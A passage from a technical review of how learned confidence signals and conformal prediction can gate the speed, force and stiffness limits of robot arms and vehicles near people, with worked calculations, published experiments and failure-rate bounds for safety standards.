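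In the kitchen, the score could be the predicted gap between a hand and the arm's path. Suppose the engineers have 29 recordings in which a hand entered the path, and the largest gap the model predicted in them was 31 cm. For a 5% miss rate, the rank is 30 × 0.95 = 28.5, rounded up to 29, so the threshold is the largest gap, 31 cm. The gate may open only when the predicted gap is larger than that.

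Luo and colleagues tested the method on a system that warns drivers about other road users, using an off-the-shelf model that forecasts their movements. Two driving datasets supplied about 50 to 70 unsafe examples each. Over a hundred random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the target, and on one dataset the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. They also tested a warning system for failed robot grasps. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failures and gave false alarms on 4% of good grasps.

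Safe examples aren't used to set this threshold, so it doesn't matter how rare danger is in the recordings. Engineers can stage as many hazards as they like with a dummy hand, provided the staged hazards resemble real ones.

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a threshold set from a small sample can still miss too many hazards. With 29 examples and the largest gap as the threshold, the chance that this particular threshold misses more than 5% of hazards is 0.95^29, or 23%. Luo and colleagues compare their method with the standard way of certifying a fixed threshold, which by their formula takes about 600 unsafe examples to show a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence. This comparison overstates the difference, because 59 examples are enough if the system misses none of them (0.95^59 is just under 5%). Confidence in the threshold that the robot will use therefore takes about twice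 as much data as the original 29 examples.

Feldman and colleagues built an alarm that doesn't need a predefined safety score. In one simulation, a quadcopter flew past four obstacles that its controller did not know about, and 52% of flights crashed. They stored the quadcopter's state at 25 crashes. The alarm sounds when a new state is close enough to a stored crash, relative to its distance from the nearest stored safe state. They set the cut-off using each crash's distance to its nearest neighbour among the other 24, so the same 25 crashes both define the danger zone and calibrate it. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights crashed.

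In the version with a human judge, the alarm worked from camera images. The judge stopped 45 of 200 simulated flights because they seemed likely to miss an opening. With 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, the alarm's average miss rate stayed below the target at every setting and with every image compression method used.

In one experiment, the calibration data left out a failure mode. A quadcopter could start on either side of a room, and flights from each side tended to hit different obstacles. When all the calibration flights started on one side, the miss rate rose well above its 5% target as more test flights started on the other. When a quarter of the calibration flights started on the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of test flights tried.

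Suppose a kitchen robot's gate misses 5% of hazards like those in its calibration set, and one hazard in five is of a kind that nobody recorded, such as a child's fingers inside a drawer. If the gate misses all of the unrecorded kinds, its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%.

Acting on the alarm can create hazards that nobody recorded. Feldman and colleagues tried a controller that steered around the whole danger zone. It still crashed in 32% of flights, now at the corners of the obstacles, outside the zone. A gate has a similar problem if its calibration recordings show the arm at 0.15 m/s but the arm moves at 0.8 m/s once the gate opens. A hand that was safe at the lower speed may not be safe at the higher one, so the recordings have to show what is dangerous at the looser limit.

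### Familiar scenes can be dangerous, and strange ones harmless

Out-of-distribution detection relies on the model performing well in familiar situations. In tests by Gu and colleagues, OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, completed only 54% of its runs on ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, even after further training on that benchmark. A detector that always classed those tasks as familiar would have caught none of the failures.

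Some failures involve only familiar parts. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a cup put in the wrong spot, where both the cup and the movement look normal. In their table-setting task, a network that tracked each object separately caught 55% of the faulty steps, and a network that also received the distances and angles between objects caught 84%. Both networks represent each object only by its centre point, so neither could tell a knife lying with its blade towards a person from one lying the safe way round.

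The reverse error, a false alarm, is easier to produce. A new tablecloth is unfamiliar, and so is almost any kitchen that the manufacturer did not record. Feldman and colleagues tested a version of their alarm that used only the distance to safe flights, and it gave many false alarms because new starting points could be far from any recorded flight. Gu and colleagues describe the same problem for VLAs, which are meant to handle new tasks. A detector that treats every new task as a failure would keep the gate closed for the work that the owner bought the robot to do.

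Some of these errors remain however good the score is and however large the calibration set. Suppose that in 30% of dangerous moments the fingers are behind the drawer front, so the camera image looks just like an image of a safe kitchen. An alarm that sounds on 5% of safe images also sounds on 5% of these and misses the other 95%. Its overall miss rate is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%.

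The general rule is that for any alarm,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d

where d is the total variation distance between safe and dangerous inputs. This distance is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. The rule follows directly from the definition, since d is the largest possible difference between how often any alarm sounds on dangerous inputs and how often it sounds on safe ones. Luo and colleagues make the same point about their safety scores: even with unlimited data, the overlap between safe and unsafe examples fixes the best available trade-off. To do better, the robot needs different information, such as a second camera inside the drawer or a touch sensor on its edge.

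OOD detection is also difficult because "unfamiliar" covers every distribution except the training one. Any detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs accepts some region of possible inputs, and it will miss any new kind of situation whose images all fall inside that region. No detector can therefore be guaranteed to catch unfamiliar situations in general without an assumption about what they look like. A detector can do well only against particular kinds of unfamiliar situation, which its designers have to name and test.

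### How well a VLA's confidence tracks success

Researchers usually measure these signals by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but hard to relate to a gate. The table below relates the two, assuming that the scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width.

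| AUROC | Failures missed if the alarm sounds on 5% of good runs |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.64 | 87% |
| 0.78 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

By symmetry, the right-hand column also gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold misses only 5% of failures. A gate with an AUROC of 0.78 and a 5% miss rate would stay closed in 71% of the moments when the looser limit was safe. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, so the table is only a rough guide to how good a signal has to be.

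The simplest signal is the VLA's own confidence. Some VLAs assign a probability to each option when choosing an action, as a language model does when choosing a word, and a low probability might mean trouble. In the simulations by Gu and colleagues, four ways of summarising these probabilities had average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Variation among ten sampled actions scored 0.71 on unfamiliar tasks, and the best probe scored 0.78. On the real arm, no method scored above 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks.

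Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, got an even lower AUROC of 0.45 for OpenVLA on LIBERO, using the confidence of its least certain action component. The model therefore tended to be slightly more confident in runs that failed. With only 100 test runs, chance could easily produce a figure that far below 0.5, so the result shows no sign that the confidence is useful but doesn't establish that it is misleading.

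Godwin then retrained part of OpenVLA to make its confidence informative. The training compared moments from about the same point in successful and failed attempts at the same task, and pushed the model to be more confident in the successful one. By the same measure as before, the AUROC rose to 0.73. Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs, too small a drop to be sure of. A simple linear probe that did not change the robot's behaviour reached 0.64, and the test was too small to show that retraining was better. Godwin did all of this in simulation, without setting an alarm threshold or acting on alarms.

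Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, argue that probes do badly because of their labels. Gu and colleagues label every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything had gone wrong. Ma and colleagues had people mark the moment when each run went off course, but only for the 15% of training runs on which a first version of their detector was least certain. They trained on three LIBERO tasks and tested on the other seven, whereas Gu and colleagues trained on seven.

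Their better detector distinguished failed runs from successful ones with AUROCs of 0.82 for π0 and 0.83 for π0-FAST. For judging individual steps, which matters more to a gate, it scored 0.91 and 0.86. On whole OpenVLA runs it scored 0.50, which is chance. When they retested the probe from Gu and colleagues on the same tasks, it scored 0.68 on π0 and 0.55 on OpenVLA, down from the 0.73 that Gu and colleagues had reported for each. The harder split may explain most of the drop.

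The first version of the detector was trained without human labels, on the assumption that jerky or inconsistent actions indicate failure. This worked fairly well on π0-FAST, with an AUROC of 0.74 on new tasks. On π0 the AUROC was 0.30, so the detector usually ranked successful runs as more suspicious than failed ones. Ma and colleagues observed that π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, while π0-FAST tends to swing wildly. Calm, consistent movement may therefore be a sign of failure in π0, even though it is a good sign in π0-FAST. A manufacturer that updates its VLA can't assume that the gate's old confidence signal will still rank failures as more suspicious than successes.

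The method of Huang, Gu and colleagues doesn't need action probabilities, which is useful because π0 and similar models don't produce them. They convert their coin-flip score into a probability of success by fitting a simple curve to a small set of labelled successes and failures. This probability is an estimate and doesn't guarantee a limit on either missed hazards or false alarms. They report that handing over to an expert when confidence was low raised the success rate compared with never handing over, but handing over to a competent expert at random would probably raise it too.

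## How is a confidence signal connected to a speed or force limit?

A confidence signal, even one with a high AUROC, protects people only if it changes how the arm moves. Engineers have connected the signal to the arm's motion in three ways. A *switch* uses a detector to choose between a learned prediction and a worst-case one. A *graded* design lowers the allowed speed as the region where a person might be grows. With a *model-set limit*, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, proposes how stiffly or how hard the arm should push.

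### Switching from a forecast to the worst case

SODA-MPC, a pedestrian system built by Contreras and colleagues, works as a switch. It uses model predictive control (MPC) to drive a simulated car towards a person crossing the road. The car plans a path several seconds ahead, follows the first part and then plans again, about every 0.2 seconds. Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14. Feeding the predictions back into the networks extends the forecast to the end of the run.

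Before each new plan, the system computes λ_max, the variance of the ten predictions in the direction where they vary most. If λ_max is at or below its threshold, the car plans around the average forecast. If it is higher, the car ignores the forecast and plans around the *reachable set*, which contains every point the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 m/s in any direction. The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 calibration scores, so about 4% of normal predictions should exceed it.

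Each method controlled the car in 20 simulations. In ten, the pedestrian followed a recorded crossing. In the other ten, the pedestrian followed the recording for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, as someone might to stage an accident for insurance money.

| What the car plans around | Normal crossing: car gets past safely | Pedestrian runs at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 70% | collisions |
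| Forecast plus a conformal margin | 60% | collisions |
| Reachable set only | never reached its goal | no collisions |
| Forecast or reachable set, chosen by the detector | 60% | no collisions |

The reachable set is a poor default because it grows so fast. The car starts about 40 m away at 10 m/s, so its first plan has to allow for a person running for four seconds, or 18 m in every direction, on a road 7.2 m wide. The conformal margin failed because its size came from the errors on normal crossings, which give no information about a person who charges at the car.

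The samples are small, and the gap between 70% and 60% is one run in ten. Zero collisions in ten attacks is encouraging, but a system that collided in 26% of such attacks would avoid collisions in all ten about one time in twenty.

The detector gave a false alarm in 12 of 270 checks on normal behaviour (4.4%) and flagged 210 of 230 checks on the running pedestrian (91.3%). Only the false-alarm rate is guaranteed, because the calibration examples were all normal. The 91.3% detection rate was measured on one scripted kind of strange behaviour.

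All 20 missed checks were among the first two after the pedestrian changed course. There were ten runs, so the detector missed the change at both of these checks in every run and caught it at the third. By then 0.4 to 0.6 seconds had passed, in which a runner at 4.5 m/s covers two to three metres. The car had room to spare, but a robot arm next to a person would be too close for that delay.

Contreras and colleagues also tested the detector with Trajectron++, a much larger forecasting model, on recordings of real traffic. They flagged a pedestrian's whole trajectory if any single moment exceeded the threshold. The detector caught 211 of 230 altered trajectories (91.7%) but also flagged 869 of 6,230 normal ones (13.9%). The threshold still allowed about 4% false alarms per moment, and these add up over a whole trajectory. The detector ran only on these recordings and did not control anything.

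### Hand-written switches and learned ones

A designer could give the confidence signal to a learned controller and let it learn how to use the signal during training. Huang and colleagues compared this approach with a hand-written switch on a simulated four-lane motorway with 50 other cars. They trained one driving policy to go fast and another only to avoid collisions. A separate network predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps later, as a score that rose as the gap shrank. The switch added a conformal margin to that score and chose the cautious policy whenever the total passed a threshold, so a smaller predicted gap or greater uncertainty made that choice more likely.

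The learned alternative received the same prediction and margin as extra inputs and trained on the fast policy's reward. All training was at 20 to 30 m/s, but some tests allowed up to 50 m/s. A run lasted 40 seconds unless the car crashed first.

| Policy | Average run, speeds as in training | Average run, speeds up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s |
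| Trained to use the margin | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |
| Hand-written switch | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

Some of the switch's advantage comes from driving more slowly. But when Huang and colleagues varied its threshold and compared it with switches that used other uncertainty measures, including an ensemble, the switch drove faster at the same collision frequency. They attribute the learned policy's weakness to the margin always being small during training, so the policy never learned what to do when it was large. This problem would affect any controller that learns from familiar conditions how to behave in unfamiliar ones, which is a reason to write the gate's rule by hand.

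### Making the speed depend on the margin

A switch gives the kitchen arm two speeds, whatever the size of the doubt. A graded design uses the size of the region around the predicted wrist. Suppose the arm is a distance d from the predicted wrist, the region has radius r, and the arm must be back at its default speed v₀ when it reaches the region's edge. It travels at speed v for a reaction time t, then brakes at a rate a. The highest allowed v is the one for which

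v·t + (v² − v₀²)/2a = d − r

The arm that Svarny and colleagues tested reacted in 0.1 s and braked at about 2.3 m/s². With those figures, a default of 0.15 m/s and a predicted wrist 30 cm away, the allowed speeds are:

| Radius of the region | Allowed speed |
|---|---|
| 9 cm | 0.79 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.50 m/s |
| 28 cm | 0.18 m/s |

A small increase in uncertainty slows the robot arm slightly, so it doesn't switch abruptly between two speeds. The prediction region has to contain the wrist for as long as the arm takes to slow down, so its radius has to be calibrated on whole motions rather than single moments.

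The radius must also vary from one moment to the next, or it can't be used to adjust the limit as confidence changes. Dividing each error by the ensemble's disagreement makes the radius vary, but then the arm moves fastest when the ensemble's members agree most, even if they agree on a wrong prediction. Engineers therefore need to check coverage separately for each band of speeds.

Huang and colleagues tested a gradual version on a real four-legged robot that followed a path using a camera to track its position. The tracking software tended to fail when the robot moved fast, so a network predicted ten times a second whether it was about to fail. If the prediction plus its margin was high, the robot multiplied its speed setting by 0.8, and otherwise by 1.1. In the harder tests, the setting could range from 0.8 to 4. Slowing from 4 to 0.8 takes eight steps, or 0.8 seconds, and speeding up again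 takes 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The robot followed its path more accurately than one that ignored the margin, though usually a little more slowly.

The network gave many false alarms, so Huang and colleagues had the robot treat a prediction as a false alarm and speed up if the prediction minus the margin was below 0.2 and the prediction plus the margin was above 1.1. Both conditions can hold only if the margin is more than 0.45, on a prediction scale from 0 to 1, so the robot sped up when it was least certain. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a lost position estimate, but a gate with this rule would be dangerous near people because it could miss a hazard when the network was unsure.

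### Letting a model choose the stiffness

Force is harder to adjust by degrees than speed, because the right force depends on what the arm is doing. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can interpret the task to help VLAs with this, since they normally output positions without accounting for how hard the arm pushes to reach them. The arm behaves as if a spring connected the gripper to a target position. The VLA moves the target, and a vision-language model sets the spring's stiffness.

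About once a second, the vision-language model receives two camera images, the instruction and the latest force reading. It classifies the arm as moving freely, approaching an object, touching it or retreating, then proposes a stiffness for each of three directions, highest in free motion and lowest in contact. Another loop reads the force sensor 1,000 times a second and multiplies the proposed stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, so it can soften the arm but never stiffen it beyond the proposal. The factor falls when the force passes a threshold.

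The model sets the stiffness, and a formula gives the damping from it. The force threshold is fixed, and Zhang and colleagues give 30 N as an example. They also fix the range of the scaling factor, based on experience, and tell the model what range of stiffness is permitted. They report more successes and fewer force violations than with the VLAs alone, in simulation and on a real arm.

The scaling factor lowers the arm's stiffness but does not cap its force. Suppose the model proposes a stiffness of 1,000 N/m for a stuck drawer and the target is 10 cm beyond the gripper. The arm pulls with 100 N, and the fast loop can cut this to 20 N by lowering the stiffness to 200 N/m. But if the VLA keeps moving the target while the drawer stays shut, then once the target is 70 cm beyond the gripper, even this softest setting pulls with 140 N, which is the limit for sustained force on a trapped hand.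 The arm therefore needs a separate hard limit on force.

The system also has no confidence signal. If the model mistakes a wrist behind the handle for a swollen runner, it proposes the same high stiffness as for a runner, and only the force reading can correct the mistake. Conformal prediction could add a check. Engineers would measure the highest safe stiffness in 99 test situations and divide the model's proposal by it in each one. If the 95th smallest ratio were 1.6, the arm would divide every future proposal by 1.6, and the resulting stiffness would be safe in 95% of similar situations. The hard part is measuring the highest safe stiffness in situations varied enough to resemble a kitchen.

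### Letting the geometry choose the contact energy

A force limit can also vary with the situation without any learned judgement of risk. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system that limits the kinetic energy of a possible contact. It computes every place the arm and each part of a person's body could reach in the next moments, assuming people move at up to 1.6 m/s. If the arm and the person cannot meet, the arm runs at full speed. If they can, the system checks whether the arm could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of the arm, and applies the energy limit for that kind of contact.

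These are the limits for a hand, with the equivalent speeds for an arm whose effective mass is 4.26 kg. Thumm and colleagues calculated that mass for their arm at the point of contact.

| Shape of the part that hits the hand | Hand may be trapped | Hand is free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.15 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.97 m/s) |

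An edged tool may therefore move four times as fast when the hand has room to recoil. One entry looks odd because it allows a free hand to take more energy from a wedge than from a blunt object. This happens because the blunt limits come from the ISO standard, while the others come from experiments on skin damage that used animal dewclaws in place of human skin.

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated the arm working beside them. With SARA shield, the arm covered about 93% of the distance it would have covered with no safety system, compared with 39% at a fixed speed of 0.25 m/s. Without the check for trapping, it covered 82%, even with a blunt tool. The table gives the same limits for a blunt tool whether the hand is trapped or free, so the limits alone do not explain the gain from the check. On a real arm, SARA shield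 reached 94%, against 56% for a system that stops before any contact can happen.

This is a bigger gain than is claimed for most learned gates, and the method uses no confidence signal. But it needs the positions of people's limbs with a known maximum error, and a map of everything a person could be trapped against. A factory can supply this information, but a home may not be able to. The method also assumes that people do not push themselves into the arm. Learned predictions could make the system less cautious by replacing the 1.6 m/s worst case with a conformal region, but the guarantee would then be only statistical.

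### Getting back to the default in time

In every one of these designs the arm sometimes moves under a looser limit, and it has to be able to get back to the default before anyone is hurt. For speed, the condition is

detection delay + reaction time + time to slow down ≤ time until contact

Higher speed makes this harder. Going from 0.4 to 0.8 m/s doubles the arm's braking time, from 0.17 to 0.35 s, and quadruples its braking distance, from 3.5 to 14 cm. Kinetic energy also quadruples. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg, it rises from 0.34 J, below the 0.49 J limit for a blunt blow to the hand, to 1.36 J, almost three times the limit.

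The kitchen arm only has to slow from 0.8 to 0.15 m/s, at which its energy is about 0.05 J. It takes 0.1 s to react and 0.28 s to brake, and travels 21 cm in that time. A hand coming towards it at 1.6 m/s travels 61 cm in the same time. The hand therefore has to start at least 0.83 m away, and any delay in detecting it increases that distance.

| Detection delay | Clear distance the arm needs |
|---|---|
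| none | 0.83 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.31 m |
| 0.6 s | 2.27 m |

With a delay of 0.6 s, about as long as SODA-MPC's detector took to notice the running pedestrian, the gate could open only if nobody was within 2.3 m, which would not happen very often in most kitchens.

A gate that always kept these distances would not need a confidence signal, because ordinary speed and separation monitoring already lets an arm move fast when people are far enough away. A learned gate is useful only if it lets the arm move fast at shorter range, for example when a hand is resting 40 cm away and the model predicts it will stay there.

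Suppose the prediction is wrong and the hand moves towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. They meet after 0.17 s. Even if the gate closes the instant the hand moves, the arm slows only to 0.64 m/s before contact and hits with about 0.9 J, nearly twice the limit. Because no detector can prevent an impact above the limit at that range, the hand's safety depends on the prediction being right. This is why the miss rate among moments when the gate is open matters so much.

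Detectors are more useful against problems that build up slowly, such as fading daylight or flour on a lens. The arm then has seconds to react, provided that it has somewhere safe to go. SODA-MPC does not check for a safe option. When the detector raises an alarm, the car starts planning around the reachable set, but the switching rule does not ensure that a collision-free plan still exists.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, fill that gap by planning the retreat in advance. At every step the robot makes two plans that share the same first move. One uses learned perception to pursue the task, and the other leads to a *recovery set*, the states in which the robot can stay safe without its camera, such as being landed for a drone or stopped for an aircraft. The retreat plan uses only sensors that are still reliable, such as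 a speed sensor. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot carries out the retreat plan from the previous step.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, and its fallback was to land. The version with two plans slowed down before the road until it had found a retreat to the far side, then crossed. A version that worked out its retreat only after losing its camera had to land on the road. Planning the retreat in advance also changes the robot's normal behaviour and makes it somewhat slower. For the kitchen arm, this could mean approaching the drawer from the side that leaves room to back away.

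Sinha and colleagues first set the largest perception error the controller can tolerate. A fault is the first moment in a run when the error exceeds this limit. They calibrate the monitor on recorded faults, so the guarantee limits missed alarms. An alarm after the fault counts as a miss, which makes the standard much stricter than a detection rate averaged over many checks. The bound on misses includes an extra term for any difference between the recorded faults and later ones, and they say this term can't be bounded tightly without further assumptions.

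Tests of the monitor used a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. The vision network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. With 100 calibration runs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the aircraft did not leave the runway in any of the 900 test runs. In over 80% of the runs where it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway. False alarms were close to zero even at a permitted miss rate of 5%. However, the calibration runs came from the same mix of weather as the tests, which is the favourable case for the monitor. The drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

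SARA shield uses a stricter method to meet the timing condition. In each control cycle, which lasts about six milliseconds on the real arm, it checks one step of the intended motion followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. If the whole sequence is safe, the arm takes that step. If not, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle. The arm therefore only enters states from which the shield has already verified a safe stop.

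A learned gate could use this structure by granting the looser limit for one cycle at a time. The permission would expire unless the gate renewed it, so the stricter limit would return if a camera froze or the program crashed, even if the fault went undetected.

### The same condition for force

For force, the time allowed to react depends on how long the body can tolerate the higher force. As Thumm and colleagues describe the ISO rules, the limit for a trapped hand is 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that. If the kitchen arm is pulling slowly with 180 N and the drawer pinches a finger, the force is within the first limit, and the arm has half a second to get below 140 N.

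Thumm and colleagues' simple contact reaction took up to 0.1 s, which leaves the gate about 0.4 s of the half-second allowance to recognise the finger. A vision-language model that updates once a second, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' system, would often be too late. The half-second allowance also assumes blunt contact. If the drawer front has a sharp edge, the 0.02 J limit for a trapped hand applies, and the gate has to stay closed unless it has already ruled out fingers there.

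Pulling on a stuck drawer also stores energy in the arm. An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m stores 5 J at 100 N and 16 J at 180 N. When the drawer breaks free, that energy sets the drawer and the arm moving, and closing the gate afterwards does not remove it. The robot therefore has to check for someone standing in front of the drawer before it starts pulling.

### Opening and closing too often

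A confidence signal that hovers near its threshold can open and close a gate many times a minute. In one normal run, for example, a false alarm made SODA-MPC switch briefly to the reachable set and then back. At about five checks a second, a 4% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every five seconds if the checks are independent. In practice false alarms cluster, so the interruptions would be fewer but longer.

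Waiting for two or three alarms in a row before closing would remove many of these interruptions, but each extra 0.2 s check delays detection and adds about half a metre to the clear distance that the kitchen arm needs. Waiting for several clear checks before reopening only keeps the arm at its default limit for longer. The safe arrangement is therefore to close the gate at the first alarm and reopen it slowly, as Svarny and colleagues did with their filter. If the gate stayed closed for two seconds after each false alarm, and the alarms came every five seconds on average, the arm would spend roughly 30% of its time at the default limit unnecessarily.

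Another remedy is to use two thresholds, a strict one for opening the gate and a looser one for keeping it open. This stops small fluctuations in confidence from switching the arm back and forth between limits. But the looser threshold determines how long the arm stays fast, so engineers have to calibrate its miss rate.

Raising a stiffness limit needs extra care because it can add stored energy while the arm is pressing on something. If the arm's target is 5 cm beyond the surface, a jump from 200 to 1,000 N/m immediately adds 1 J to the controller's virtual spring, about twice the energy limit for a blunt blow to the hand. The gate should open only when the arm is not pressing on anything, or after the controller has moved the target back to the gripper's actual position.

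Sinha and colleagues avoid rapid switching because their system never returns to normal operation after an alarm. Their guarantee covers only the first fault in a run, and they leave the statistics of switching back for future work. That suits an aircraft that can wait on the runway for help. Under the same rule, one false alarm in the morning would keep a kitchen robot at its default limit for the rest of the day unless someone reset it. That person would have no better evidence than the robot that the scene was familiar again.

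## Can such a gate reach the failure rates that safety standards ask for?

Robots that share a workspace with people commonly have to reach performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The prediction margins described above fail much more often. If the kitchen arm predicts a wrist's position once a second and is wrong 1% of the time, it makes 36 errors an hour. Most of those errors are harmless, so the rate of dangerous failures depends on both how often predictions fail and how often a failed prediction leads to a collision.

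*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) estimates at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a system that watches people through cameras and passes its predictions to the SARA shield controller. This is slightly under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d.

### From two cameras to 130 spheres

In their earlier tests of SARA shield, Thumm and colleagues used motion-tracking equipment and a worst-case speed for every body part. The new system replaces these with cameras and a learned prediction. It works in five steps:

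1. Two cameras film the person. A network called YOLO26 finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is.
2. Triangulation combines the two images into positions in three dimensions and carries the uncertainty over.
3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. It also predicts a covariance matrix for each joint at each step.
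4. The system draws a sphere around each predicted joint position. With 13 joints and ten steps, that makes 130 spheres.
5. SARA shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules, for instance from elbow to wrist, and adds the thickness of the limb. The arm takes its next step only if neither that step nor the braking after it could touch a capsule.

Split conformal prediction sets the radius of each sphere, using errors divided by the model's uncertainty, √λ_max. Each of the 130 combinations of joint and step gets its own threshold q from the calibration set, and its sphere has radius q√λ_max. Thumm and colleagues set the coverage to 99.99%, so each sphere should miss its joint about once in 10,000 predictions. Between predicted steps, which are 40 ms apart, the radius grows at 2 m/s, or by up to 8 cm. In this study the shield allows no contact while the arm is moving, so the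 contact-energy limits are not used.

A gradient-based monitor scores both the camera image and the sequence of poses for unfamiliarity. Its thresholds flag about 10% of normal inputs. When it flags an image, the system replaces the pose from that image with the one it had predicted for that moment. The motion network needs 50 poses in a row, so without a substitute, one flagged image would make every prediction fail for the next two seconds. If each image had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, 92% of predictions would fail for this reason.

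On recorded data, the substitution cut the share of unusable pose sequences from 16.6% to 12.6% and raised the average position error by 1.9%, to 55 mm. The 16.6% share is far below 92% because flagged images cluster, which also matters for sample sizes, as explained below.

The substitution reduces safety. Thumm and colleagues point out that their conformal guarantee is not calibrated on reused predictions. They argue, plausibly, that an old prediction is still more like the calibration data than a flagged image is. But for up to 0.4 seconds after an alarm, the arm can keep working from a forecast made before the alarm, whereas a cautious gate would fall back to the default limit at once.

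### From a missed joint to a failure rate per hour

Thumm and colleagues extend PFH_D from component failures to errors of prediction, with the formula

PFH_D = N_h × P(F) × P(D | F)

- N_h is the number of safety checks in an hour. The shield checks once every 4 ms, which makes 900,000.
- P(F) is the probability that a prediction fails, meaning that at least one of the 130 joint positions lies outside its sphere.
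- P(D | F) is the probability that a failed prediction leads to a dangerous failure, meaning that the arm touches the person although the shield had judged the movement safe.

The formula needs no term for collisions that occur when the prediction holds, because the arm has nothing to hit if every joint is inside its sphere and no capsule meets the arm.

To estimate P(F), they ran the system on recordings of a person it had not been trained on, and 436 predictions failed. To estimate P(D | F), they placed the person from those failed predictions at random positions and angles within 10 m of a simulated robot, itself at a random point in a pick-and-place routine. The arm touched the person in four of 265 billion such trials.

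Four contacts in 265 billion trials is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but another run could have produced eight contacts, or none. Thumm and colleagues therefore replace each observed rate with an upper confidence bound, the *Clopper-Pearson* limit, which is the highest true rate at which so few events would still be believable. They ask for 99.999% confidence in the final figure, so each of the two bounds may be wrong only about once in 200,000 times. At that level, four observed contacts have to count as about 21.5, and P(D | F) is at most 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Their bound on P(F) is 1.3 × 10⁻². The result is

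900,000 × 1.3 × 10⁻² × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The spheres missed their joints at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, but the bound on P(F) is much higher, at one prediction in 77, because a prediction fails if any of its 130 spheres misses. If misses were independent, the failure rate would be 1 − (1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁴)^130, or about 2.1%. The real rate is lower because misses tend to occur together in the same prediction.

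The 1.3% is also a confidence bound, not the observed rate. This is clearest for another version of the system, which had a miss rate of 10⁻⁶. At most 130 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of its predictions can have failed, but the reported P(F) is higher, at 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The network and its calibration reduce the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10⁻², and the simulated geometry reduces it by a further ten orders of magnitude. The claim to level d therefore depends mostly on people usually being out of the arm's way, and on most misses being too small or in the wrong place to matter.

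### Smaller spheres, but a higher failure bound

Thumm and colleagues compared four ways of drawing the spheres. The worst-case model starts from the person's last estimated pose, with its own conformal margin, and assumes every joint can move in any direction at 2 m/s, which they take from the machine-safety standard ISO 13855.

| How the spheres are drawn | Miss rate per joint and step | Median volume | 95th-percentile volume | Simulated contacts | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
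|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case model, 2 m/s | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 4 | 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Learned uncertainty, not calibrated | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10⁻² |

The main result is that the median volume fell from 0.686 to 0.090 m³, a factor of 7.6. For spheres, this cuts the radius by about half, from 55 cm to 28 cm. If a hand is predicted to be 60 cm from the arm, the arm has 32 cm to slow down, compared with 5 cm under the worst-case model.

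The learned system's failure bound is about six times higher than the worst-case system's. The worst-case row is slightly inconsistent, because its P(F) of 2.87 × 10⁻³ and zero contacts give a bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which would make the gap a factor of eight. Both systems stay below 10⁻⁶, but the learned one uses nearly all of that allowance to let the arm work closer to people. That may be a sensible trade, but the 7.6 alone doesn't reflect the higher failure bound.

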